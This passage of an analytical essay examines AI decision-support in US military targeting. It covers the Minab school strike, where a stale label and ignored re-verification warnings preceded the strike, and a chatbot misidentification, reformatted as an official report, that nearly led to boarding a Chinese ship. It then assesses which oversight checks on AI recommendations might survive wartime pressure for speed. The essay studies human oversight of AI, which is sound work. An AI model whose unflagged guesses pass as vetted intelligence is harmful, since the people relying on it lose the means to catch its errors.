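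Most of the first day's targets were probably deliberate ones that staff had chosen well in advance, so dividing the hours by the targets, which gives about a minute and a half each, doesn't show how much review each one got. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* describes plans that go back decades, with hundreds of locations added in the last weeks before the attack. Lawyers review a nominated target, and a three-star commander usually approves it.

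The important number is therefore how long staff spent updating old entries, which nobody has published. Three people who know the vetting process told the Post that, given the speed and scale of the campaign, older targets may not have had updated vetting. If a proper update, with a new picture and a search of public sources, took four hours, which is a guess, then updating 1,000 targets would take 4,000 hours, or about 24 people working 12-hour shifts for two weeks. That is not large compared with the effort of preparing a war. Finding trained people might be harder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career and that even in 2017 the jobs were hard to fill.

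### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime by the United States.

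The school building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Iran fenced it off from the base between 2013 and 2016, The New York Times (2026) reports. Satellite pictures show that the watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The label that the Defense Intelligence Agency passed to Central Command still marked the school as a military target.

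Much of what is known about the records comes from a Los Angeles Times investigation, which The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

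The imagery was seven years old. At the 2% monthly rate of change assumed for the warehouse, the label would have only an 18% chance of still being right. A naval base probably changes more slowly than a warehouse, but even at 0.5% a month the chance would be about 66%. Imagery that old was by itself a good reason to recheck any target.

#### The warnings

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises what three sources told CNN. They said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". They believed that this contributed directly to the strike.

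This is probably the most important evidence in the military record for designing an evidence-gap display. The system flagged the right type of problem before the strike, but people went ahead anyway. In the experiments, a flag fails when nobody notices it or when it covers the wrong thing. Here, by CNN's account, officials knew about the warnings and decided there was no time for them.

The wording of the warnings may have mattered. *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that senior officials received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". A warning about a whole list gives no reason to check a particular building in Minab first. A warning such as "occupant not confirmed for seven years; map shows a school" would be much harder to ignore. It is unclear whether the platform also showed anything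 that specific for the school.

Target vetting is an optional step in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this step. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Either Central Command skipped vetting or the vetting missed a school with a painted sports field, and each possibility calls for a different remedy.

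According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), reviewers would also have looked at the targets one or two days before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for computer-vision software to compare new pictures with old ones, but a reviewer with only the old information would see nothing odd.

Several layers of review gave less protection than they appeared to. If five independent checks each caught half of all bad entries, about 3% would get past all five. But the reviewers seem to have all relied on one old record, so once one of them had accepted it, the others probably would too.

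According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. They might have provided independent information, because specialists assigned to map civilians would have started from a different question and different sources. But with so many targets, they might not have reached this building in time.

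Wes Bryant called in thousands of air strikes and later advised the Pentagon on civilian harm until 2025. He told The Intercept (2026) that operations commonly relied on outdated imagery, but he still called the attack a failure of basic targeting standards. If old images are common, most strikes based on them presumably hit what they were meant to hit, and staff would have learned from experience that an old date is usually harmless.

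#### The dispute over AI

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people for the strike. They say human analysts had built the target list over many years, missed the changes in the satellite pictures, and overlooked public information about the school that even a search of Iranian business listings would have turned up. They think AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. The US officials quoted in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint of a New York Times story, also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

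Bloomberg's sources, who took part in the internal review, give the software a larger role. According to EconoTimes' summary of their account, military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended attacking it on the first day. The sources also said that some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations, and that work on the target list took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars.

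These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People created the wrong label, and Maven may then have turned it into a ranked recommendation. A recommendation from a system that combines many feeds can look like a fresh assessment even when it repeats an existing error. If staff accepted Maven's recommendation for that reason, they over-relied on the system, even though the original error was human.

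It is unclear how much difference this made. A former defense official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list, so the strike might have happened without Maven. The software could still have contributed by increasing the number of targets, which would have left planners less time for each. Defense One's conclusion that targeting outpaced validation depends on this possibility.

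Claude's role is even less clear. The Decoder says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but Defense One says it does not recommend targets directly. CBS News could not verify whether Claude played any part in the Minab strike. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. This is very likely true, but it does not establish whether that person had any way of seeing the mistake.

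Nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may want to protect the software, the analysts or the commanders. Egypt Independent reports that investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and that an official told CNN the delay since then reflected failures that went back years and involved many layers. As of late October the Pentagon had not published the investigation.

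#### The changes to Maven

On 22 September 2026 Bloomberg reported how Central Command had responded. According to a summary in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity around targets and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

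This is in effect an evidence-gap display. The public information is probably the most useful part, because it is a second source that doesn't carry over the old database's mistakes. In Minab, the school appeared in business listings and the play area was visible on Google Earth.

But Maven still can't correct the authoritative database. If a person has to copy each correction across by hand, a correct flag about a school could end up in the wrong system, as the 2019 note did. Some defense officials and outside experts told Bloomberg that bad intelligence could still lead to deadly mistakes.

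The flags will also produce many false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 planned targets, 10 are now civilian sites, and the software flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It would flag 8 civilian sites and 99 military ones, so reviewers would clear about 12 valid targets for every mistake they caught. That would be well worth the effort unless alert fatigue set in. The military has not released figures on how often the new flags appear, how often they are right, or what staff do with them.

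The summary also doesn't say whether staff can still bypass a flag to save time. If the CNN account is right, that matters more than how well the software detects problems. A flag is a forcing function only if someone has to resolve it before the target can go on the strike list.

Early experience with AI targeting gives no reason to assume that the software makes strikes safer by itself. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian casualty monitor Airwars, examined early US experiments with military AI in Somalia. Civilian harm increased after the technology arrived, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The increase alone doesn't show that AI was the cause, and the tools were much weaker than today's.

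### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report, as CNN revealed on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). An assessment that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme had circulated through the US military. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report.

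Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays CNN's account that a chatbot used by an analyst at Special Operations Command misidentified the ship's cargo. The analyst entered intelligence about the cargo manifest, and the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and sent the report out. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

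The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. In a chat window, a chatbot's guess is recognizable as one, and a reader might ask where it came from. In the standard format, the same guess looked like an intelligence service's report, which commanders are used to relying on. The experiments on confident prose examined the effect of fluency, but here the layout also implied that the claim had been through the usual checks.

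The final scrutiny worked, but it was a close call. None of the published accounts mentions a formal procedure that triggered it. Officials had strong reasons to check, since everyone involved would have known that boarding a Chinese ship could start an armed conflict between the two countries. In the framework of Vasconcelos and colleagues, the benefit of checking was large and obvious. The benefit was just as large in Minab, but the school was one entry among a thousand, and nothing on the record made it stand out.

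We can't tell from this story how often this kind of error gets through. A mistake about a small boat with no powerful country behind it might not have been rechecked, and reporters might never have heard about it. US Central Command did not immediately comment on the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

An easy safeguard would have been to keep the source of each claim attached to it when the format changed. If the report had included a note that a chatbot had identified the cargo, its first readers would have had a reason to check the manifest hours or days before anyone prepared to board.

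## Would militaries under time pressure keep these designs?

A note that a chatbot identified a ship's cargo takes up nobody's time, so a force has little reason to remove it. Judge-first forms, critics and gap checks all take staff time, which a force at war may decide it can't spare. Armed forces would probably keep the checks that can run while other work continues and gradually drop the ones that make a commander wait. This prediction is based on doctrine, incentives and a few precedents, because nobody seems to have published a wartime test of any of these designs.

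### Why they might drop them

Military doctrine holds that the side that decides faster has an advantage. The best-known version of this idea comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side that completes the cycle sooner changes the situation before the enemy has understood it, so the enemy keeps responding to an outdated situation. On this view, a side that pauses for two minutes loses more than the target in question, because the enemy gains two minutes in every cycle.

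The Pentagon's current policy puts similar weight on speed. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. He wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Much of the strategy concerns how quickly the Pentagon buys and fields AI rather than how quickly an analyst approves a target, but several of its orders would still affect these designs. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on "operational cycle-time" for seven priority projects. One of them develops AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). A judge-first form would make that project's monthly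 figures look worse, and the strategy doesn't require a figure for wrong strikes avoided.

Hegseth also wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, so the Pentagon would replace the model being tested before the ten-week trial proposed earlier had finished. New contracts must allow "any lawful use" of a model, which would probably stop a supplier from making a judge-first screen a condition of sale.

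Officials also describe success in terms of speed. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) recounts a sworn declaration for a lawsuit in June, in which the Pentagon's AI chief stated that a version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, praised AI tools for sifting vast amounts of data "in seconds", in remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) also lists faster decisions among the strategy's main aims.

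Newer tools will probably add to the pressure. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes software built on AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. According to an Economist article cited by Small Wars Journal, American engineers expect targeting systems to go from handling 400 targets to 5,000 in the near future, a rate "beyond human scope". If that happens, an analyst filling in a two-minute form would become the slowest part of the system, which engineers usually try to remove.

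Rivals make it harder for any one force to slow down. If one side pauses before each strike and the other doesn't, the slower side may lose aircraft and launchers it could have saved. Each government can then use the other's speed to justify its own. The argument for speed is strong for mobile launchers and missile defence, but weak for fixed targets such as warehouses, which will still be there next week.

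There may also be little demand for these designs. Larry Lewis told Newsweek on 26 November 2026 that militaries rarely ask for features that reduce civilian harm. Lewis has directed research on AI at the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, and spent a decade leading many of the Pentagon's studies of lessons from real operations (Just Security, *Larry Lewis*). If militaries don't ask for forcing designs, suppliers have no commercial reason to add them and make their products slower, especially when some users find the designs more complex and trust them less.

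The changes to Maven after Minab are an exception, because Central Command wanted such features. They suggest that militaries want these features after a disaster and may lose interest as people forget it. The Pentagon's 2022 plan on civilian harm came a year after the Kabul strike. Resources for that work have shrunk drastically since early 2025, although the policies remain on paper, according to Just Security.

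### Why they might keep some

Wrong strikes also waste weapons. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs at least $2 million, and stocks are limited. By the earlier estimate, forcing might prevent eight wrong strikes per 1,000 targets, which would save at least $16 million in missiles for 167 hours of reviewers' time. That comparison leaves out the people in the buildings. It favours checks less clearly when the weapon is a cheap drone, or when the force would rather strike the 48 good targets that reviewers would turn down.

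The political damage can be greater. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that good oversight brings strategic advantage. Even a lawful strike can divide a coalition, anger a country whose help a peace settlement needs, or stop a local community from passing on intelligence. Summers accepts that Western forces can't keep their present model of oversight at machine speed, and wants allies to redesign it and agree which judgments humans will still make before the systems are fully in place.

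The damage from wrong strikes gives governments a good reason to keep these checks, but it gives a targeting cell a weaker one. The analyst loses time on every prompt, while the damage from a wrong strike usually appears weeks later and falls on diplomats, other units and, above all, the victims' families. Concern about this damage will keep a check in place only if senior leaders require it of people who mainly notice the delay.

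Most planned targets also allow time for these checks. A force that has spent years compiling a target list would have difficulty arguing that it can't spare ten more minutes on each entry. Time does run short near the end of planning, when hundreds of new targets arrive and the attack date is fixed. Even then, the problem is mostly staffing, which a force can solve by starting earlier or training more people.

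#### What the law requires

The law of armed conflict gives commanders a reason to check targets beyond their own interest. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated data in Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A 2023 revision of the Pentagon's law-of-war manual also instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. So if an analyst answers "can't tell" about the warehouse, the strike legally shouldn't go ahead yet.

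The word "feasible" weakens the requirement. Lawyers usually take it to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, so a commander can argue that a check was not feasible in the time available. No rule sets how much time is enough.

Better software may change what is feasible, though. If a program can search public maps around every target overnight, a commander can hardly argue that there was no time to check them. Evidence-gap displays could therefore raise the legal standard as they spread.

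Legal liability could give commanders a reason not to want these designs. Human Rights Watch notes that serious violations of the laws of war are war crimes when committed deliberately or recklessly. A logged warning such as "map shows a school" would be strong evidence against anyone who ignored it, so a cautious legal office might prefer a display that records less. Whether the law encourages militaries to keep these designs may depend on whether investigators treat a missing check as seriously as an ignored one.

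#### Slow steps that have survived

Armed forces already keep some slow steps. US rules of engagement have long required positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the object of an attack is a legitimate military target. US forces apply a two-person rule to nuclear weapons, under which nobody may be alone with a weapon and a missile launch needs two officers acting together. In British targeting, as Summers describes it, a legal adviser says whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser says whether it should. Human Rights Watch says that US forces had in recent years come to rely on several intelligence sources and on teams that advise on civilians near a target.

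These examples show that armed forces can tolerate friction under some conditions. The two-person rule has survived partly because a mistake would be catastrophic and partly because nobody launches nuclear missiles every day, so the rule never slows daily work. Positive identification applies to every strike, and it has survived partly because it is flexible. For example, the team behind the Kabul strike believed it had identified its target.

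A form that requires staff to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation would be a frequent and rigid demand if it applied to hundreds of targets a day. Armed forces might keep the form while the answers become perfunctory. That may be likelier than abolishing the form, and worse because it would leave a misleading record of independent judgment.

### Four things the answer depends on

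#### Does the check delay the strike?

Commanders resist checks that delay a strike much more than checks that need extra staff. Some checks can run while the missile is in flight. A Tomahawk flies at roughly 880 kilometres an hour, so one launched from 600 kilometres away takes about 40 minutes to arrive. An analyst could spend part of that time reviewing the files on the target, and crews can redirect some versions of the missile in flight.

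Checking a target while the missile is in flight fits the legal duty to cancel an attack when new facts emerge, but the strike goes ahead if the analyst finishes late or finds something doubtful and hesitates. Recalling a weapon also takes more nerve than declining to launch one. Parallel checks are therefore suitable as a second look after a proper first review, but are a poor replacement for it.

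Faster tools could make time for the check. If software cut the time needed to choose a weapon and a route from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, a two-minute check would still leave the force almost 18 minutes faster than before. But commanders will soon compare the two minutes with the 20 seconds instead of the original 20 minutes. A designer would do better to include the check from the first day than to add it later, when everyone will notice the delay.

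Software can also do some of the checking. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes AI tools that look for signs of civilians quickly enough to keep up with targeting. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, thinks AI could help militaries improve their record while people remain accountable. Militaries under time pressure seem most likely to keep these tools, because analysts don't have to do anything until the tools find something. But, as described earlier, people may take the absence of a warning as approval.

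#### Can anyone measure the benefit?

A military can measure precisely how much cognitive forcing delays its strikes, but it may never be able to detect the benefit. Suppose forcing cut the share of strikes that hit the wrong target from 5% to 4.2%, in line with the earlier estimate of eight fewer per 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, analysts would need the true outcome of nearly 11,000 strikes with forcing and as many without it. The US campaign against Iran struck about 13,000 targets, and nobody has published what each one turned out to be.

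Claims in the other direction have the same problem. Advocates say that Maven made targeting more accurate, but Shabibi (2026) found no evidence of this in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. If neither side can prove its case from results, the side whose preferred measure is reported monthly will tend to win the argument, and at present that measure is cycle time.

#### Who may switch it off?

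CNN reported that officials ignored warnings before the Minab strike for expediency, so a check that users can skip may fail when it matters. The person responsible for the pace of operations is the worst person to decide whether to skip it. But a check that nobody can skip could get people killed if missiles are already in the air.

In the January strategy, Hegseth created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board is meant to speed up AI adoption, and Hegseth did not mention review steps in targeting. Still, its power is broad enough to raise doubts about any safeguard that exists only in Pentagon policy and not in law.

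#### Does it survive the second month of a war?

The evidence is thin and mostly discouraging. Israeli officers told *+972 Magazine* that the army at first checked a random sample of the Lavender system's results by hand. They said that about two weeks into the war, after the sample suggested 90% accuracy, officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence behind each name. The Israeli military disputes the account. If it is right, the army dropped the check because the sampled accuracy was acceptable.

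The air campaign against Iran does not settle whether militaries would keep these designs, because Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets covers only 38 days. In a second month, the list of long-planned targets would probably run down, and newly found ones would arrive with shorter deadlines. Reviewers would probably be tired, and they would have approved thousands of strikes without learning of a mistake. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns that a force's habitual use of these systems can make civilian harm seem normal.

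The number of strikes often falls after the opening days of a campaign, which leaves more time for each one. A force might then be able to do more checking in the second month than in the first. It would need to keep up the habit in the meantime, though, because dropping a check in a crisis is easier than restoring it later.

### What could hold the designs in place

Good intentions probably won't protect a check for long, so the table lists the main rules and mechanisms that might. In the table, "could" means that nothing prevents the rule or mechanism from covering decision-support systems, but that no published rule applies it to people's reliance on them.

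| Device | Covers decision-support systems? | Tried? |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase rules that test overreliance | Could | Not publicly |
| On by default, with a logged waiver | Could | Waivers exist for autonomous weapons |
| Planted errors | Could | Yes, in airport security |
| Limits on reviewers' workload | Could | Yes, in medical laboratories |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | No, unless they are part of a weapon | In force |
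| Senate defence bill for 2027 | Partly | A proposal in July 2026 |
| House defence bill for 2027 | Yes | A proposal in July 2026 |
| Pause after grave civilian harm | Yes | No |
| UN draft on autonomous weapons | No | No |

#### Devices a force could build itself

A military has the most influence over software before buying it. Congress's defence law for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses and guidelines for buying new ones, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Such an assessment could easily measure only the software's accuracy, not how analysts use it. In early tests, for example, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow, Just Security reports. Purchase requirements could instead include a test of how often trained analysts accept the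 software's wrong labels and reject its right ones, which the supplier would repeat after each major model update. With a new model every 30 days, the test would have to be short, perhaps a fixed set of old cases that takes each analyst an afternoon.

A default with a logged waiver keeps the check on unless a named person turns it off and gives a reason. The Pentagon already has a similar rule for autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive most of the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. In targeting, someone would have to sign their name next to "occupant not confirmed for seven years" before the entry went forward.

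Each waiver should cover only one target, since a single signature for a whole list would defeat its purpose. A general who spent one minute on each of 1,000 waivers would need nearly 17 hours, and would probably delegate the job or sign without reading. Two hundred waivers would take a little over three hours. Logged waivers therefore work only when combined with selective friction, which applies extra checks to only some targets.

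Planted errors would solve much of the measurement problem. For years, airport software has inserted images of guns or bombs into X-rays of real luggage and told screeners right after they respond whether the threat was real. This measures performance and may also keep people alert. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching simulated baggage missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Seeing more errors, even planted ones, could offset part of this effect.

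A targeting cell could do the same with invented recommendations that contain a known flaw, such as two reports from one informant. At 340 targets a day, the average pace in Iran, one invented recommendation for every 50 real targets would mean about seven a day and about 200 a month. A month's results would be enough to estimate the cell's overreliance to within roughly seven percentage points, and the reviewers would have about 2% more work.

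A planted target might reach a weapon, so the software would have to give each one coordinates that no weapon would accept and remove it as soon as the reviewer answered. Analysts may also resent being tested, or learn to recognise the planted targets. Nobody has described using planted errors in live targeting, so a force should try them in an exercise first.

Rules could also require a minimum number of minutes per target. Such a rule is easy to write, but an analyst can satisfy it by staring at the screen. Limiting the number of targets per person is harder to evade. US laboratories have had a similar limit since the early 1990s. After reports that overworked staff were missing cancers in cervical smears, federal regulations limited each technician to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work. That allows almost five minutes per slide.

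The comparison is fairly close, since both jobs involve looking for a rare and deadly mistake in a long series of ordinary images, for an employer that gains from speed. But a laboratory can leave a slide until the next day, and a force can't always do that with a target. A limit that applied only to deliberate targets would avoid most of this difficulty. The force would then need more staff instead of more time, and staff are easier for it to provide.

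#### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must also review autonomous weapon systems before development and deployment unless an exemption applies, according to the Department of Defense's announcement of the 2023 version.

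The directive governs weapon systems, including semi-autonomous weapons and their functions for finding and ranking targets. A planning program that proposes a warehouse for someone else to strike is not a weapon, and a person formally makes the decision, so recommendations from such programs fall largely outside the directive. It also does not define how much time or information makes human judgment "appropriate".

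The directive may be changing. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days, as part of a memorandum on speeding up the use of AI, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the revision.

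#### Bills in Congress

Senators introduced several military AI bills in May and June 2026, mostly about autonomous weapons, but a few provisions come close to the designs discussed here. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs, which is a form of selective friction. Like any trigger based on the model's uncertainty, it would miss errors the model makes with high confidence.

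Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require tests of how people and machines work together in settings with realistic numbers of civilians. A proposal from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would have the Pentagon study when AI improves or degrades the performance of its own staff. The Kelly-Cotton proposal comes closest of all the proposals to ordering the missing experiment.

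Some arms-control experts told Responsible Statecraft that the exceptions in two of the Democrats' bills could make them ineffective. One of the two bills, Gillibrand's, would not restrict semi-autonomous systems.

Parts of these bills found their way into the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which is much more likely to become law than a stand-alone proposal. In July 2026 Just Security described the two chambers' versions:

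- **Senate:** the text covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. It would require training in how to question or override an AI's output. A repository would record system failures and, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* adds, near misses. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that a provision from Kelly would write Directive 3000.09 into law, which would put it beyond the reach of the Barrier Removal Board.
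- **House:** the Pentagon would have to extend the directive to AI that supports or materially influences decisions about force, including planning, target development and recommendations to engage.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called the House text a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He reasoned that ordinary planning involves many specialists who check one another, while an AI may weigh the same factors in a way nobody can inspect. Retired Air Force lieutenant general Bill Bender also favours oversight, but worries that Congress would be slow to loosen the limits as the software improves. That worry applies to forcing functions too, because their value depends on how often the AI is wrong. A rule that tied the amount of friction to the AI's measured error rate would loosen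 automatically as errors became less frequent.

The Senate text leaves a gap by defining "ultimate human responsibility" partly as being able to supervise, intervene in or terminate "the use of force by the system". Maven advises the people who use force but doesn't use force itself. An analyst who approved each recommendation after 20 seconds could have stopped any of them, and so might satisfy the definition.

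None of the Senate bills specifies how much time or information an operator needs. Just Security finds that the legislation doesn't address the pace of AI-supported operations, and notes that the US military tends to resist limits on pace. A law could therefore pass with strong language on human judgment without giving reviewers more time. The House and Senate still have to agree on one text, which they usually do in December or January.

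#### Pressure from outside the Pentagon

Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) proposes that when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military should stop using the AI system involved for similar missions until an independent review has examined the data and the approval process. The idea comes from software companies, some of which stop releasing new features once a service has failed more than an agreed amount. The proposal would cover decision-support systems directly, but no armed force has adopted it.

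Commanders would find it hard to accept suspending a system in the middle of a war, and the prospect would give them a reason to dispute every report of civilian deaths. An enemy could also invent reports to trigger a suspension. A milder version would keep the system running but require a full judge-first review for the same type of target, which would take staff time without reducing capability. Commanders might accept that, and it would restore the slower review when people had the clearest reason to want it.

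Hearings can embarrass a department into answering questions if it attends. In March 2026 Human Rights Watch called on Congress to hold a hearing on how US forces distinguish civilians from combatants and what part AI plays. On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group within the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI, and the hearing notice mentioned decision-support systems. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

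The five witnesses listed by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) came from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon. The armed services committees, not the commission, write the defence bill. So the hearing put the problem on record but produced no figures on review times or overridden warnings. These were still open questions in November, when *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting.

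International rules give militaries less reason to keep these designs. A UN expert group has discussed autonomous weapons for about twelve years without producing a binding instrument or an agreed definition, according to an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft. The group's 2025 drafts describe such a weapon as a system that can identify or select a target and engage it without a person intervening in those tasks. That description doesn't cover systems in which an analyst approves each strike, however briefly.

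The UN has begun separate talks on military AI in general, which could cover decision-support systems. For the June 2026 round, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) called for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Governments building such systems are unlikely to agree, but they might more easily accept a duty to record how long each human review took. Those records would reveal little about their methods and would show whether the reviews were real.
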